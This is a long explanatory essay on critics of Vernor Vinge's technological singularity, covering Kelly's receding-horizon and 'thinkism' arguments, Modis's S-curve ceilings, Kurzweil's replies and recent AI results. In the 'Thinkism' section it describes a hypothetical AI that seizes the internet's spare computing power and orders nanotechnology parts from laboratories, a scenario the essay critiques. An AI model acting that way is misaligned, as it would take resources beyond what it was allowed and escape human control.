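# Skeptics of the Singularity's Event Horizon: Kevin Kelly, Theodore Modis, Paul Allen and Others

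## What Vinge claimed, and the different ways to deny it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive technological progress. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, gave the idea its name and best-known form. He expected progress to become extremely rapid from then on and held that humans living before the singularity could not foresee what would follow. Many writers call this limit on foresight an event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole from which no light or other signal can escape.

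Between 2006 and 2012, several technically minded writers rejected this picture. The best known are Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired magazine; Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts by fitting growth curves; and Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, who wrote with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. Others appeared in a 2008 special report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. They agreed that the idea of the Singularity was flawed but disagreed about why, and some did not challenge Vinge's claim about foresight. Their objections are easier to judge once Vinge's argument is split into its separate claims.

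### The argument of 1993

The fullest statement of the case is Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build superhumanly intelligent computers, or large computer networks might "wake up". The links between people and computers might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. The first three depend on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years largely because of that trend. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

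Once such minds exist, they do the inventing. Vinge saw no reason why they should not invent still smarter minds, on a shorter time scale. The mathematician I. J. Good had described this loop in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion", and Vinge quoted him at length. In a 1995 talk that Damien Broderick reports in *Excerpts from The Spike*, Vinge allowed that the first conscious machine might take extra decades of research. He cared about what people, or the machine itself, would build five months after that.

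Vinge compared how large the change of pace might be to the rise of humans among the animals. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, because their variants have to succeed or fail in the world itself. Humans can run the trial in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such mental trials at much higher speeds would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. The analogy supports a single jump in speed better than it supports a runaway, because humans did not go on to produce smarter humans at shorter and shorter intervals.

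The last step in Vinge's argument is that we cannot foresee what follows. He called the event a singularity because, once it comes, "our models must be discarded" and the world follows different rules. He thought science fiction writers had felt this first, since they try to write specific stories about what technology may do. More and more of them, he wrote, "felt an opaque wall across the future". This claim relies on a difference in kind between minds, because a process that is merely fast can still be predictable. Vinge separated "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind better than ours in some way that speed cannot supply. He asked whether a thousand years of thinking by a dog would add up to any human insight.

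Vinge put the point most flatly in *Singular Visionary* (1995), a Wired interview by Kevin Kelly, who published his first attack on the idea eleven years later. Kelly described a singularity as the point at which a mathematical function goes infinite, and asked what that meant for a culture. Vinge replied, without addressing the infinity, that his vision was "very narrow". If humans ever make machines as smart as themselves, he said, machines smarter than any human will soon follow, and the human era will end. He used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". He also allowed more time than he had in 1993. He said that the Singularity would come within fifty years if his ideas were true, and that fifty years would probably be enough to show in detail why if they were false.

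Elsewhere he was less absolute. In the 1993 paper he offered guesses about the world after the Singularity, among them minds that communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech and that can copy and merge parts of themselves. In his conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he wrote only that what comes beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". But in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he again described events "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". A single successful forecast about a world with superhuman machines would refute the claim of complete unknowability but not the milder one, which is also closer to what Vinge did in practice.

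### Vinge's own doubts

Vinge wrote in his 1993 paper, "Well, maybe it won't happen at all," and described what failure would look like. He cited Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against machine minds, but discussed the brain's computing power at greater length. At a 1992 workshop, most participants had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed. If they were right, the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge thought hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the complex design work.

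By 2005 Vinge's worry had shifted to software. He suggested that its effectiveness might grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, so decades of exponential improvement in chips would bring only slow, linear improvement in what they can do. In the 2007 talk he imagined the consequences: big software projects fail, demand for better chips dries up, and Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) ends without any physical barrier in sight. Skeptics were making similar arguments in the same years, but in both talks Vinge still called the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. He had also argued in 1993 that if it can happen it will, because the economic and military advantages of automation are too great for any ban to hold.

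### Where the "event horizon" comes from

The phrase "event horizon" appears nowhere in Vinge's 1993 paper. He had earlier compared the Singularity to a black hole, but to its center rather than its event horizon. In a January 1983 Omni article, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he wrote that the coming change would be as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As Stewart Brand explains in *The Singularity* (1999), a giant star can collapse until its gravity lets nothing escape, not even light. The event horizon is where things disappear from view, and the singularity is the object at the center, where the laws of science break down.

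Brand seems to have been the first to apply the metaphor of an event horizon to the Singularity. He was guest editor of the issue of Whole Earth Review that carried Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a revised version of the paper. In his introduction he described a metaphorical "event horizon" beyond which "everything becomes unrecognizable", but left open whether society was approaching one. Others took up the phrase. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of AI, sorted ideas of the Singularity into three schools, named one of them "Event Horizon" and listed Vinge as its only advocate. By the following June the phrase was familiar enough for Glenn Zorpette to use it without explanation in his introduction to IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008).

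In a March 2008 conversation, published in edited form in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), David Orban brought up the "event horizon interpretation" of the Singularity. Vinge replied that he was probably more strongly on its side than most people were, and added that a goldfish could not understand their interview. But he said the horizon may be a moot point if people become smarter themselves on the way to the Singularity. He recalled that in 1982 Moravec had told him "I intend to ride that curve" and had agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because someone taking part would find the transition smooth.

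Moravec's remark fits the physics fairly well. According to general relativity, a traveler falling into a large enough black hole notices nothing unusual on crossing the horizon, which only limits what people outside can see. In the metaphor, the limit therefore depends on where the observer is, and it need not mark any break in events. Writers on the subject often confuse the horizon with the singularity at the black hole's center. Kelly, in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), described a point past which nothing about an object's future can be known, and called the disruption there a singularity. The confusion matters because an argument that nothing will become infinite applies to the center and has little bearing on the horizon.

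The case for a horizon also has a gap, because someone who can't predict a superior mind's individual steps may still be able to predict some things about where it will end up. Yudkowsky stated the strong form of the case with a chess example, arguing that to know where the computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level. That is true of the moves, but a weak player facing Deep Blue can predict with great confidence that Deep Blue will win.

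### Kurzweil's version

Many of the skeptics were responding as much to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who based his Singularity on measured trends, as to Vinge. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that a thousand dollars would buy, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He argued that when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over, so overall growth continues. He estimated that the general rate of technical progress was itself doubling every decade. By extending such curves, his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the Singularity at about 2045, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *The Singularity Is Far*.

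Vinge also used the hardware trend to estimate his dates, but he defined the Singularity by its cause, the creation of minds smarter than ours. Without such minds, he wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches. Kurzweil defined it by the pace of change. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006) he called it "a future period" in which change is so fast and far-reaching that it irreversibly alters human life. A period has no sharp boundary, and in his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) Kurzweil agreed with Kelly that the Singularity is "not a discrete event".

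The two men also disagreed about how much people can foresee. In 2001 Kurzweil described the event horizon as other people's view and replied that humans have enough power of abstraction to make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity. In 2006 he adopted the horizon as the right metaphor, but he meant that it is difficult to see past. He still thought people could infer what lies on the other side, as his many forecasts required. Yudkowsky pointed out that extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the view that such a future is unpredictable.

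### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the later argument depends on two kinds of curve. One is exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by a constant percentage per unit of time. Its formula is x = e^(kt), where t is time, k sets the rate, and e is a constant of about 2.718. The quantity doubles every 0.693/k units of time. It becomes enormous but is finite on every date. It grows by the same factor over any ten years, so the curve has the same shape everywhere and no date on it stands out.

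Hyperbolic growth follows x = C/(T − t), where t is time, C is a constant and T is a fixed date. Suppose C is 100 and T is 100 years from now. Then x starts at 1, reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after 75 years and 8 after 87.5 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 100 years. When t reaches T, the formula divides by zero and x has no finite value. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, which exponential growth never reaches.

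Exponential and hyperbolic growth differ in their feedback. An exponential quantity grows at the rate kx, a fixed percentage of its size. A hyperbolic quantity grows at the rate x²/C, so that percentage rises as the quantity grows. Intelligence would grow roughly this way if each gain raised the percentage rate of further gains in proportion. Vinge called his runaway "exponential", but his description of smarter minds arriving on ever shorter time scales sounds faster than that.

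Shrinking intervals are not enough for a singularity, however. If successive doublings took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time would still grow without limit and x would never become infinite. The "double" exponential growth that Kurzweil reported, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, behaves roughly this way. Kurzweil said explicitly in 2001 that his growth rates stay finite and there is no mathematical rupture.

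Vinge's claim did not depend on a literal singularity, where some quantity becomes infinite. In his 2005 slides, he explained the mathematical analogy as a place "where some regularity property is lost" and added that nothing necessarily becomes infinite there. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic formula that fits past data gives at most a date by which the formula must fail. Proving that technology will grow exponentially or more slowly would therefore rule out a literal singularity, but it would not settle whether superhuman minds would be hard to foresee.

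### Four claims, and who denies which

Vinge's thesis can be divided into four claims:

1. Superhuman AI will come within decades (arrival).
2. Progress will then run away, as smarter minds build still smarter ones (runaway).
3. There is an identifiable threshold between the time before and the time after (threshold).
4. Humans cannot foresee what lies beyond it (unforeseeability).

Vinge held the threshold claim least firmly. In 2005 he distinguished a "hard takeoff", a transition that might take less than 100 hours, from a "soft takeoff" lasting years, whose exact beginning and end might be debatable. The runaway depends on the arrival, at least in his version. Unforeseeability also depends on the arrival but not on the runaway, because a superhuman mind that never managed to build a better one might still do things that nobody could anticipate. Vinge based unforeseeability on the gulf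 between kinds of mind, which growth curves do not measure.

Kurzweil, usually counted as the Singularity's leading advocate, accepts the arrival and a smooth form of the runaway but rejects a sharp threshold and strict unforeseeability. The skeptics differ in which claims they dispute. Kelly disputes the threshold in his 2006 essay, arguing that an exponential always seems about to shoot upward, and the runaway in a second essay from 2008, arguing that intelligence without experiments cannot produce rapid progress. Modis disputes the runaway because he expects technological growth to slow and level off at a ceiling. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Allen and Greaves dispute only the date of the arrival. They suppose that a singularity "might one day occur", but they expect the difficulty of understanding the brain to delay it for a very long time.

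## Kevin Kelly: a singularity that always recedes, and thinking that must wait for experiments

Kelly aimed his 2006 essay, *The Singularity Is Always Near*, mainly at Kurzweil's version of the idea, which he disliked for its resemblance to religion. Kurzweil hoped to live until the Singularity and then, with the help of superhuman intelligence, never die. Kelly compared this hope to the Rapture, when some Christians expect Jesus to lift believers bodily into heaven. He repeated the comparison twenty years later, in a conversation that the historian Nils Gilman (2026) published as *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*. But Kelly also thought the idea captured something real about technological change, and he spent most of the 2006 essay separating that from the religious elements.

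### Minds that can build smarter minds

Vinge's runaway needs minds that can build better minds, and Kelly thought people were taking this ability for granted. A chimp is hundreds of times smarter than an ant, he wrote, yet no chimp can make a mind smarter than its own. He distinguished three types of mind. A Type 1 mind can imagine another intelligence but cannot replicate itself. A Type 2 mind can make artificial minds, but none substantially smarter than itself. A Type 3 mind can make a successor smart enough to build an even smarter one. Only a Type 3 mind can start a runaway, and Kelly called the idea that human minds are Type 3 an assumption.

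Kurzweil replied in May 2006 that chimps fail because they lack what it takes to create technology, such as thumbs that pivot well enough to handle objects easily. Humans, by contrast, had already begun to model regions of their own brains. He expected them to work out the principles of all several hundred regions within about twenty years and then run those principles on much faster computers.

Those twenty years are now over. Engineers have built very capable AI, but mostly by training networks on human writing and other data. In *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, Kelly traces the intelligence of language models to the thinking people put into what they wrote. He suspects that enlarging the models will bring diminishing returns, and that human-like creativity will need continuous learning or a different design. His old question is therefore still fair, though it matters less than it may seem, because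 a species of Type 2 minds could still change the world a great deal by making many copies of a human-level mind and running them fast.

### The receding horizon

Kelly's best-known argument concerns charts on which progress seems to shoot up toward infinity at a date in the near future. A quantity that stands at 1 in 2000 and doubles every decade reaches 32 by 2050. The last decade contributes 16 of the total rise of 31, or 52%. A chart of this period is nearly flat on the left and steep on the right, so a takeoff seems to begin shortly before 2050. If the chart continues to 2100, the quantity reaches 1,024, and the last decade contributes 512 of the total rise of 1,023, again just over half. The takeoff now seems to begin in the 2090s, and the value for 2050 is in the flat part, at 3% of the chart's height.

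Kelly concluded that the singularity on such a chart is a phantom. Anyone who plots exponential growth up to their own time will see a near-vertical rise just ahead, whatever the date, so the horizon recedes as time passes. The argument is correct for exponential growth.

The argument that the singularity always recedes fails for hyperbolic growth. If the doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, they add up to 20 years, so a process that starts in 2000 reaches its singularity in 2020. The time left is always twice the length of the next doubling. An observer in 2000 expects the next doubling to take 10 years and the singularity to come in 20, while an observer in 2010 expects 5 and 10, so both predict 2020.

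Writers disagree about which curve fits history. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten saw no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. He wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disagreed in a comment below the post. He pointed out that the human population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. Economic output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but over longer periods its growth rate has risen too. Christiano granted that growth rates cannot rise forever, but he thought most people would speak of a singularity if they rose very much, and he asked whether they could reach 10% or even 100% a year. The receding horizon therefore describes recent decades better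 than the long run.

Kelly also applied his argument to a chart for which it does not quite work. Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" plots major events in biological and technological history, a kind of list for which Modis supplied data. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows the time until the next event. Both scales are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the number of years by ten. The events fall along a straight line, which Kurzweil ended some thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, the singularity appeared to be happening right now. Kelly added that Benjamin Franklin would have got the same result in 1800.

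Kelly took this straight line for exponential growth, but an exponential is straight when time runs along an ordinary scale and only the other axis is logarithmic. On Kurzweil's chart, a 45-degree line means each interval between events is a fixed fraction of the time remaining until the present. This pattern is hyperbolic, and its fixed date is the day from which the compiler counts back. Franklin would have drawn the same line only if he had found as many closely spaced events just before 1800 as modern compilers find just before their own time. He might well have found them, since people remember recent events in finer detail. The problem would then be how people choose the events, which is a different objection from the one about exponential curves.

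Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a forecaster may extend a straight line only when time is plotted on an ordinary scale, and must also check that some technology can sustain the growth. He said the chart showed only that change had sped up. If so, the chart cannot be used to date the Singularity, which is the point Kelly wanted to establish.

Kurzweil's main reply was that smooth growth can still transform the world once it passes a certain level. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million, also in three doublings. The two periods looked identical on a logarithmic plot, but the second had far larger consequences.

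Kurzweil is right about this. The shape of an exponential curve gives no reason to single out a date, but a level that matters for some other reason can. In the example above, the quantity passes 100 in the 2060s however far the chart extends, so if computers match people at 100, extending the chart doesn't change when that happens. Kurzweil put the level for the human brain at 10^16 calculations per second, the top of the range from his four methods of estimating it. Kelly had called Kurzweil's comparison of neurons with transistors "very crude", which is a reason to doubt where the level lies, but not that it exists. The chart argument therefore rules out dates that people read off the bend in an exponential curve, but it doesn't settle when superhuman AI will arrive.

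### Thinkism

In *Thinkism* (2008), Kelly turned to what a superhuman machine could accomplish. He granted that one would probably arrive, possibly long before 2045, but expected "not much" to happen the next day. He was attacking a scenario in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and solves protein folding for artificial proteins in a few more. It then emails orders to laboratories and, two days later, receives the parts for a tiny device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. The scenario assumes that intelligence alone can solve problems, an assumption Kelly called thinkism.

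Kelly's case against it has three premises. First, the necessary data often do not exist yet. Nobody could find out how the body works by reading all the published papers and thinking about them, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Second, experiments on living things take time, however fast the experimenter thinks. A cell's metabolism runs at its own pace, so results take days, months or years. Third, simulations have to match reality. A computer can run a model of a cell quickly, but somebody must still check the model against real cells, at the speed of real cells.

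The point about simulations applies to Vinge's argument that machines would outpace people by running mental trials far faster. A simulation can replace a real trial only where its builders know the rules it must follow. They know all the rules of chess, but only some of those that determine how a new drug acts in the human body.

Suppose a medical project takes ten years, with four spent on thinking and six on experiments. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the four years shrink to about a day and a half. The project still takes about six years, so it is only 1.67 times faster, and speeding up thinking further would add almost nothing. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. The overall speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − p), however large s grows.

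Kelly denied that discoveries would follow a superhuman AI within the hour, the day or even the year, though he did not dispute that it would speed up science. He returned to the subject in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), where his list of assumptions that lacked evidence included the belief that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

### How far experiments can be shortened

Michael Anissimov, a writer on futurism, replied in *Think Twice* (2013) that the six years of experiments in the example might not take that long. An AI could run experiments faster and more efficiently, run many at once, or choose the most useful ones. Laboratories already had a machine that tested 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a liter of each. Anissimov also suggested that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover.

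He also questioned the premise about missing data. The ancient Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight came only in 1783. People had lenses for more than two thousand years before they built microscopes. In these cases they lacked an idea rather than a measurement. Scientists today may be able to make similar discoveries from data they already have. Nobody knows how many, which is a gap in Kelly's argument.

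How much time an AI could save depends on how the experiments are connected. Suppose the six years consist of six one-year experiments. If none depends on the result of another, a well-equipped laboratory can run them all at once and finish in a year. If each builds on the one before, they must run in sequence, but a better choice of experiments might make three of them unnecessary. A single trial that must follow patients for six years can't be shortened unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

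Anissimov accepted that physical experiments would still have to verify an AI's models, but suggested that a superintelligence's calendar "might be measured in microseconds rather than months". That may be true of its thinking, but the methods he proposed would only shorten the wait for experimental results. His historical example of rapid progress is the Second World War, during which he guessed innovation ran three to four times faster than before. That figure is generous, because engineers had begun work on radar and jet engines before the war.

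More recent optimists have also predicted a large but finite gain. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, as the Substack writer cpwalker recounts in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*. To achieve that tenfold speed-up in the invented project, an AI would have to cut the six years of experiments to one. Kelly's argument shows that faster thinking alone would not be enough, though it does not show that the speed-up is impossible.

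### Mathematics, proteins and drugs

Mathematics needs no experiments, and a computer can check a proof, so thinking alone should work there, and in 2026 it did. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that on October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) notes that the model had received about 4,000 problems, usually with one prompt per problem. Kelly drew his examples from biology and physics, so these results show the limits of his argument but don't refute it.

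AI research lies between mathematics and biology in how much experiments slow it down. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes time and money. But these experiments run on computers, so better hardware and software can speed them up in a way that isn't possible with living cells. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, describes using today's AI to build better AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He has an interest in saying so, but the possibility exposes a weakness in Kelly's case, because machines might make a lot of progress in building smarter machines before they cured any disease.

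In biology the evidence favors Kelly more. The AI in his scenario solved protein folding within hours, and in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. AlphaFold saved researchers a great many later experiments, but it relied on decades of earlier ones. Its designers had trained it on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined over about fifty years, and the judges who tested it compared its predictions with newly measured structures.

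A case from September 2026 shows the same division of labor. Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defense that biologists have adapted for editing genes. In early October 2026, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the system's function was still unknown. The search was quick because the sequences were already in the databases, but learning what the enzymes do takes laboratory work. How much Claude contributed is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude, though he did not allege deliberate copying.

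Calendar time matters most when a drug reaches patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug against a disease that scars the lungs. The company went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months, finishing in early 2021. AI shortened the drug's design, but testing it in people still took years. Xu and colleagues published results from an early trial in patients only in 2025, in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. In that trial of 71 patients, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but the trial was too small and too short to establish that the drug works.

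### A change that people notice only afterwards

Kelly considered the most important point in his 2006 essay to be that people inside a great transition cannot see it, because they could recognize the new level only from that level. To a neuron, the growth of a brain would seem like a slow accumulation of neurons, with no moment at which a mind appears. He illustrated the point with a joke in which a caveman by a fire excitedly announces that they are all talking, and another asks whether he has finished with his bone. Kelly expected life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary even as the rules governing it changed.

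He ended *Thinkism* in much the same way. He predicted that superhuman AI would come without the instant nanotechnology and immortality people expected from it. Other benefits that nobody foresaw would follow, and people would look back and decide that this was the Singularity. Kelly therefore agrees with Vinge that the outcome is unforeseeable, and adds that people living through the Singularity will not recognize it.

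The neuron is a poor model for this second claim because people, unlike neurons, keep records, compare one decade with another and argue about whether a transition is under way. In June 2025, a date that Fortune (2025) confirms, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Yet he described progress almost exactly as Kelly had, as a smooth exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

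An event horizon is also a point of no return, and Altman seems to have meant it in that sense. He can hardly have meant a strict limit on foresight, because he went on to make forecasts. He expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and mathematical results that year proved him right. By July 2026 he was saying that we are now "in the singularity", a remark that Riemer and Peter (2026) quote and dispute in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*.

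Kelly has moved in the same direction, though not consistently. When he reposted his 2006 essay in 2026, he called the technological singularity "an ongoing illusion" and added a sentence after the cavemen joke saying that singularities are visible only in retrospect. According to Nathan Gardels's *We Are Already Post-Human* (2026), Kelly told Gilman that same year that "we are already in the Singularity" and "living inside the event horizon". Gardels takes him to mean a gradual fusion of people and machines, with no sudden threshold. The statements are compatible if "illusion" refers to a sudden break and "Singularity" to the gradual change. But if singularities are visible only in retrospect, Kelly can't know that he is in one. He also doesn't treat the future as unforeseeable. *Swarm Intelligence* (2026) describes the world fifty years from now in some detail, with countless small AIs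 all around us, as necessary and as little noticed as air.

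## Theodore Modis: growth that levels off

Kelly argued that no date stands out on an exponential curve. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) made the same point about the "knee", the bend where growth seems to turn explosive. When he drew the same exponential at four vertical scales, the knee moved from time 70 to time 7. He also denied that anything real grows exponentially for long. In his view, every exponential trend is the early part of an S-curve, so the useful question is how far away the ceiling is. He gave his fullest answer in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012).

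### The logistic curve

Modis used the simplest S-curve, the logistic curve. It describes anything that grows at a rate proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. Rabbits in a fenced field are a standard example. They multiply slowly while there are few of them, fastest when the field is half full, and slowly again when little room is left. The formula is

X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t0)))

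Here X(t) is the size at time t, M is the ceiling, and t0 is the midpoint, when the size is half of M. The constant a sets how steeply the curve rises, and e is the same number as in the exponential formula.

Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the formula reduces to Me^(a(t − t0)), an ordinary exponential. The gap between the two curves widens over time. When the quantity has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential is higher than the S-curve by p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's value. This excess is about 1% when p is 1%, about 15% when p is 13%, and 100% at the midpoint.

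Modis thought most people would notice a 15% gap between a trend and an exponential. A trend that still looks exponential has therefore not passed 13% of its ceiling, so the ceiling is at least 1/0.13, or about 7.7, times the present level. This gives a minimum for the ceiling, but an argument against the Singularity needs a maximum. Modis got one from a rule of thumb that a process cannot affect society very seriously until it has achieved at least a tenth of its eventual growth. If the knee is the point where the effects become serious, it must lie at 10% of the ceiling or higher, which puts the ceiling at no more than ten times the level at the knee. In a shorter piece, *There Will Be No Singularity*, he concluded that a trend now at its knee could grow only another seven to ten times.

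Modis checked the rule against three cases. Cumulative US oil production looked exponential from 1859 to 1951. He placed its knee in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses and cumulative production was at 7% of the fitted ceiling. For transistors per chip, he relied on Gordon Moore's expectation of three more generations, or three doublings. That would multiply the count by at most eight, so the chips of 2012 were already at 12.5% of their ceiling or higher. World population was at 8% of its ceiling when, according to some historians, the population explosion began. Modis took his upper bound from the lowest figure, 7%, which puts the ceiling at 14 times the level at the knee.

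The bound is weaker than it looks, because Modis chose where to put each knee. In 2006 he had considered dating the population explosion to 1950, at 28% of the ceiling. He had also allowed chips five more generations, which put them at 3%, and set the overall limit at a factor of 100.

His chip example also contradicts the seedling rule. Intel's Pentium of 1993 had 3.1 million transistors, and by then personal computers had already changed office work. Intel's Poulson, the 2012 chip that Modis added to his chart, had 3.1 billion. If the ceiling was eight times that number, the Pentium had reached only about 0.01% of it. A technology's effect on society depends on what it can do and has little to do with how close it is to its eventual maximum.

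### How low the ceiling is

Vinge made a similar point in a short reply printed with Modis's chapter. The critical question, he wrote, is what level of computing and software is enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. A ceiling prevents the Singularity only if it lies below that level. In 2006, Modis himself put the ceiling far above Kurzweil's figure for a human brain. He assumed, though he doubted it, that supercomputers would follow Kurzweil's trend until 2045 and reach 6 × 10^23 calculations per second, sixty million times the brain figure. He then put their ultimate limit near 10^25, far below the 10^50 that Kurzweil had forecast.

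An S-curve is also hard to fit from early data, because its early part is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Modis fitted population data for two periods and got very different ceilings. The data for 1900 to 2009 gave about 9 billion people, while the data for the years 0 to 2000 gave 1,750 billion, to be reached around the year 2700. He warned that the second figure could be wrong by up to 75% at a confidence level of 90%. Even the bottom of that range, about 440 billion, is nearly fifty times the first ceiling. The error estimate covers only the uncertainty of fitting one curve, not the chance that growth will move to another curve.

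The method has had successes. Modis fitted a curve to AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988, when some forecasts were catastrophic, and projected a ceiling of 2.3% of all deaths. Later data stayed close to his curve until the mid-1990s. Better drugs then brought deaths down.

Kurzweil's reply focused on what happens after a curve levels off. He pointed out that he himself had written that each technology follows an S-curve until another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes when engineers could no longer shrink the tubes. He argued that computing speed per dollar keeps growing, and that neither population nor GDP has any bearing on it. As evidence that software improves too, he cited a production-planning problem that took 82 years to solve in 1988 and about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 in that speedup, and better algorithms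 for a factor of roughly 43,000.

Modis answered that a series of S-curves is itself bounded by a larger S-curve, and that growth slows between one small curve and the next. For example, chemists found the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and the bursts together trace one large S. But nature contains a fixed number of stable elements, and Anders Sandberg observed in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that an upper limit to knowledge is less obvious. A larger curve may exist for computing, but unless the smaller curves follow a regular pattern, nobody can infer its ceiling from them.

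In Modis's model, a large growth curve is made up of smaller ones, which get shorter as the large one nears its ceiling. He applied this to the intervals between versions of Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest, and Vista and Windows 7 only a little over half as long. He concluded that Windows technology was between 69% and 80% exhausted and would reach its end by the late 2020s. Windows 10 then broke XP's record, going more than six years without a successor, from 2015 to 2021. US oil production, one of his main examples, also started a new curve. Thanks largely to fracking, annual crude production passed its 1970 peak in 2018, according to the US Energy Information Administration.

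### The forecasts of 2012

Modis claimed that several important trends were already levelling off, and he made forecasts that anyone can now check.

Modis's limit for transistors was eight times the 2012 level, or about 25 billion on a chip if Poulson is the starting point. Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion by the company's count, which is far above that limit and almost 30 times as many as Poulson. The increase implies a doubling about every two and a quarter years, slightly slower than Moore's two. The comparison is rough, since the Apple chip also contains a large graphics processor.

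Modis expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% of people to 33% within ten years and then pause. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 5.3 billion people were online in 2022. Even if that included everyone in the United States and the EU, about 4.5 billion of the 7.2 billion people elsewhere were online, or 63%. Modis did foresee another wave of growth in Africa, China and India, but only after a decade of little change.

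His third forecast was for inflation-adjusted US gross domestic product. Kurzweil had called its growth exponential because an exponential correlated closely with the data. Modis objected that a steep line and a nearly flat one can correlate perfectly with each other, and he used a better test, on which the logistic curve fitted about three times as well as the exponential. He placed the midpoint near 2013 and predicted that growth would slow progressively from then on. According to Bureau of Economic Analysis figures, the economy grew by an average of about 2.5% a year between 2013 and 2024, compared with a little under 2% between 2000 and 2012, which included the financial crisis. The yearly increase in dollars has also grown, though it should shrink after the midpoint of a logistic curve.

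All three forecasts failed because Modis expected growth to slow sooner than it did. The logistic curve fitted past growth well in each case, but that turned out to be poor evidence about where growth would level off.

### Twenty-eight milestones

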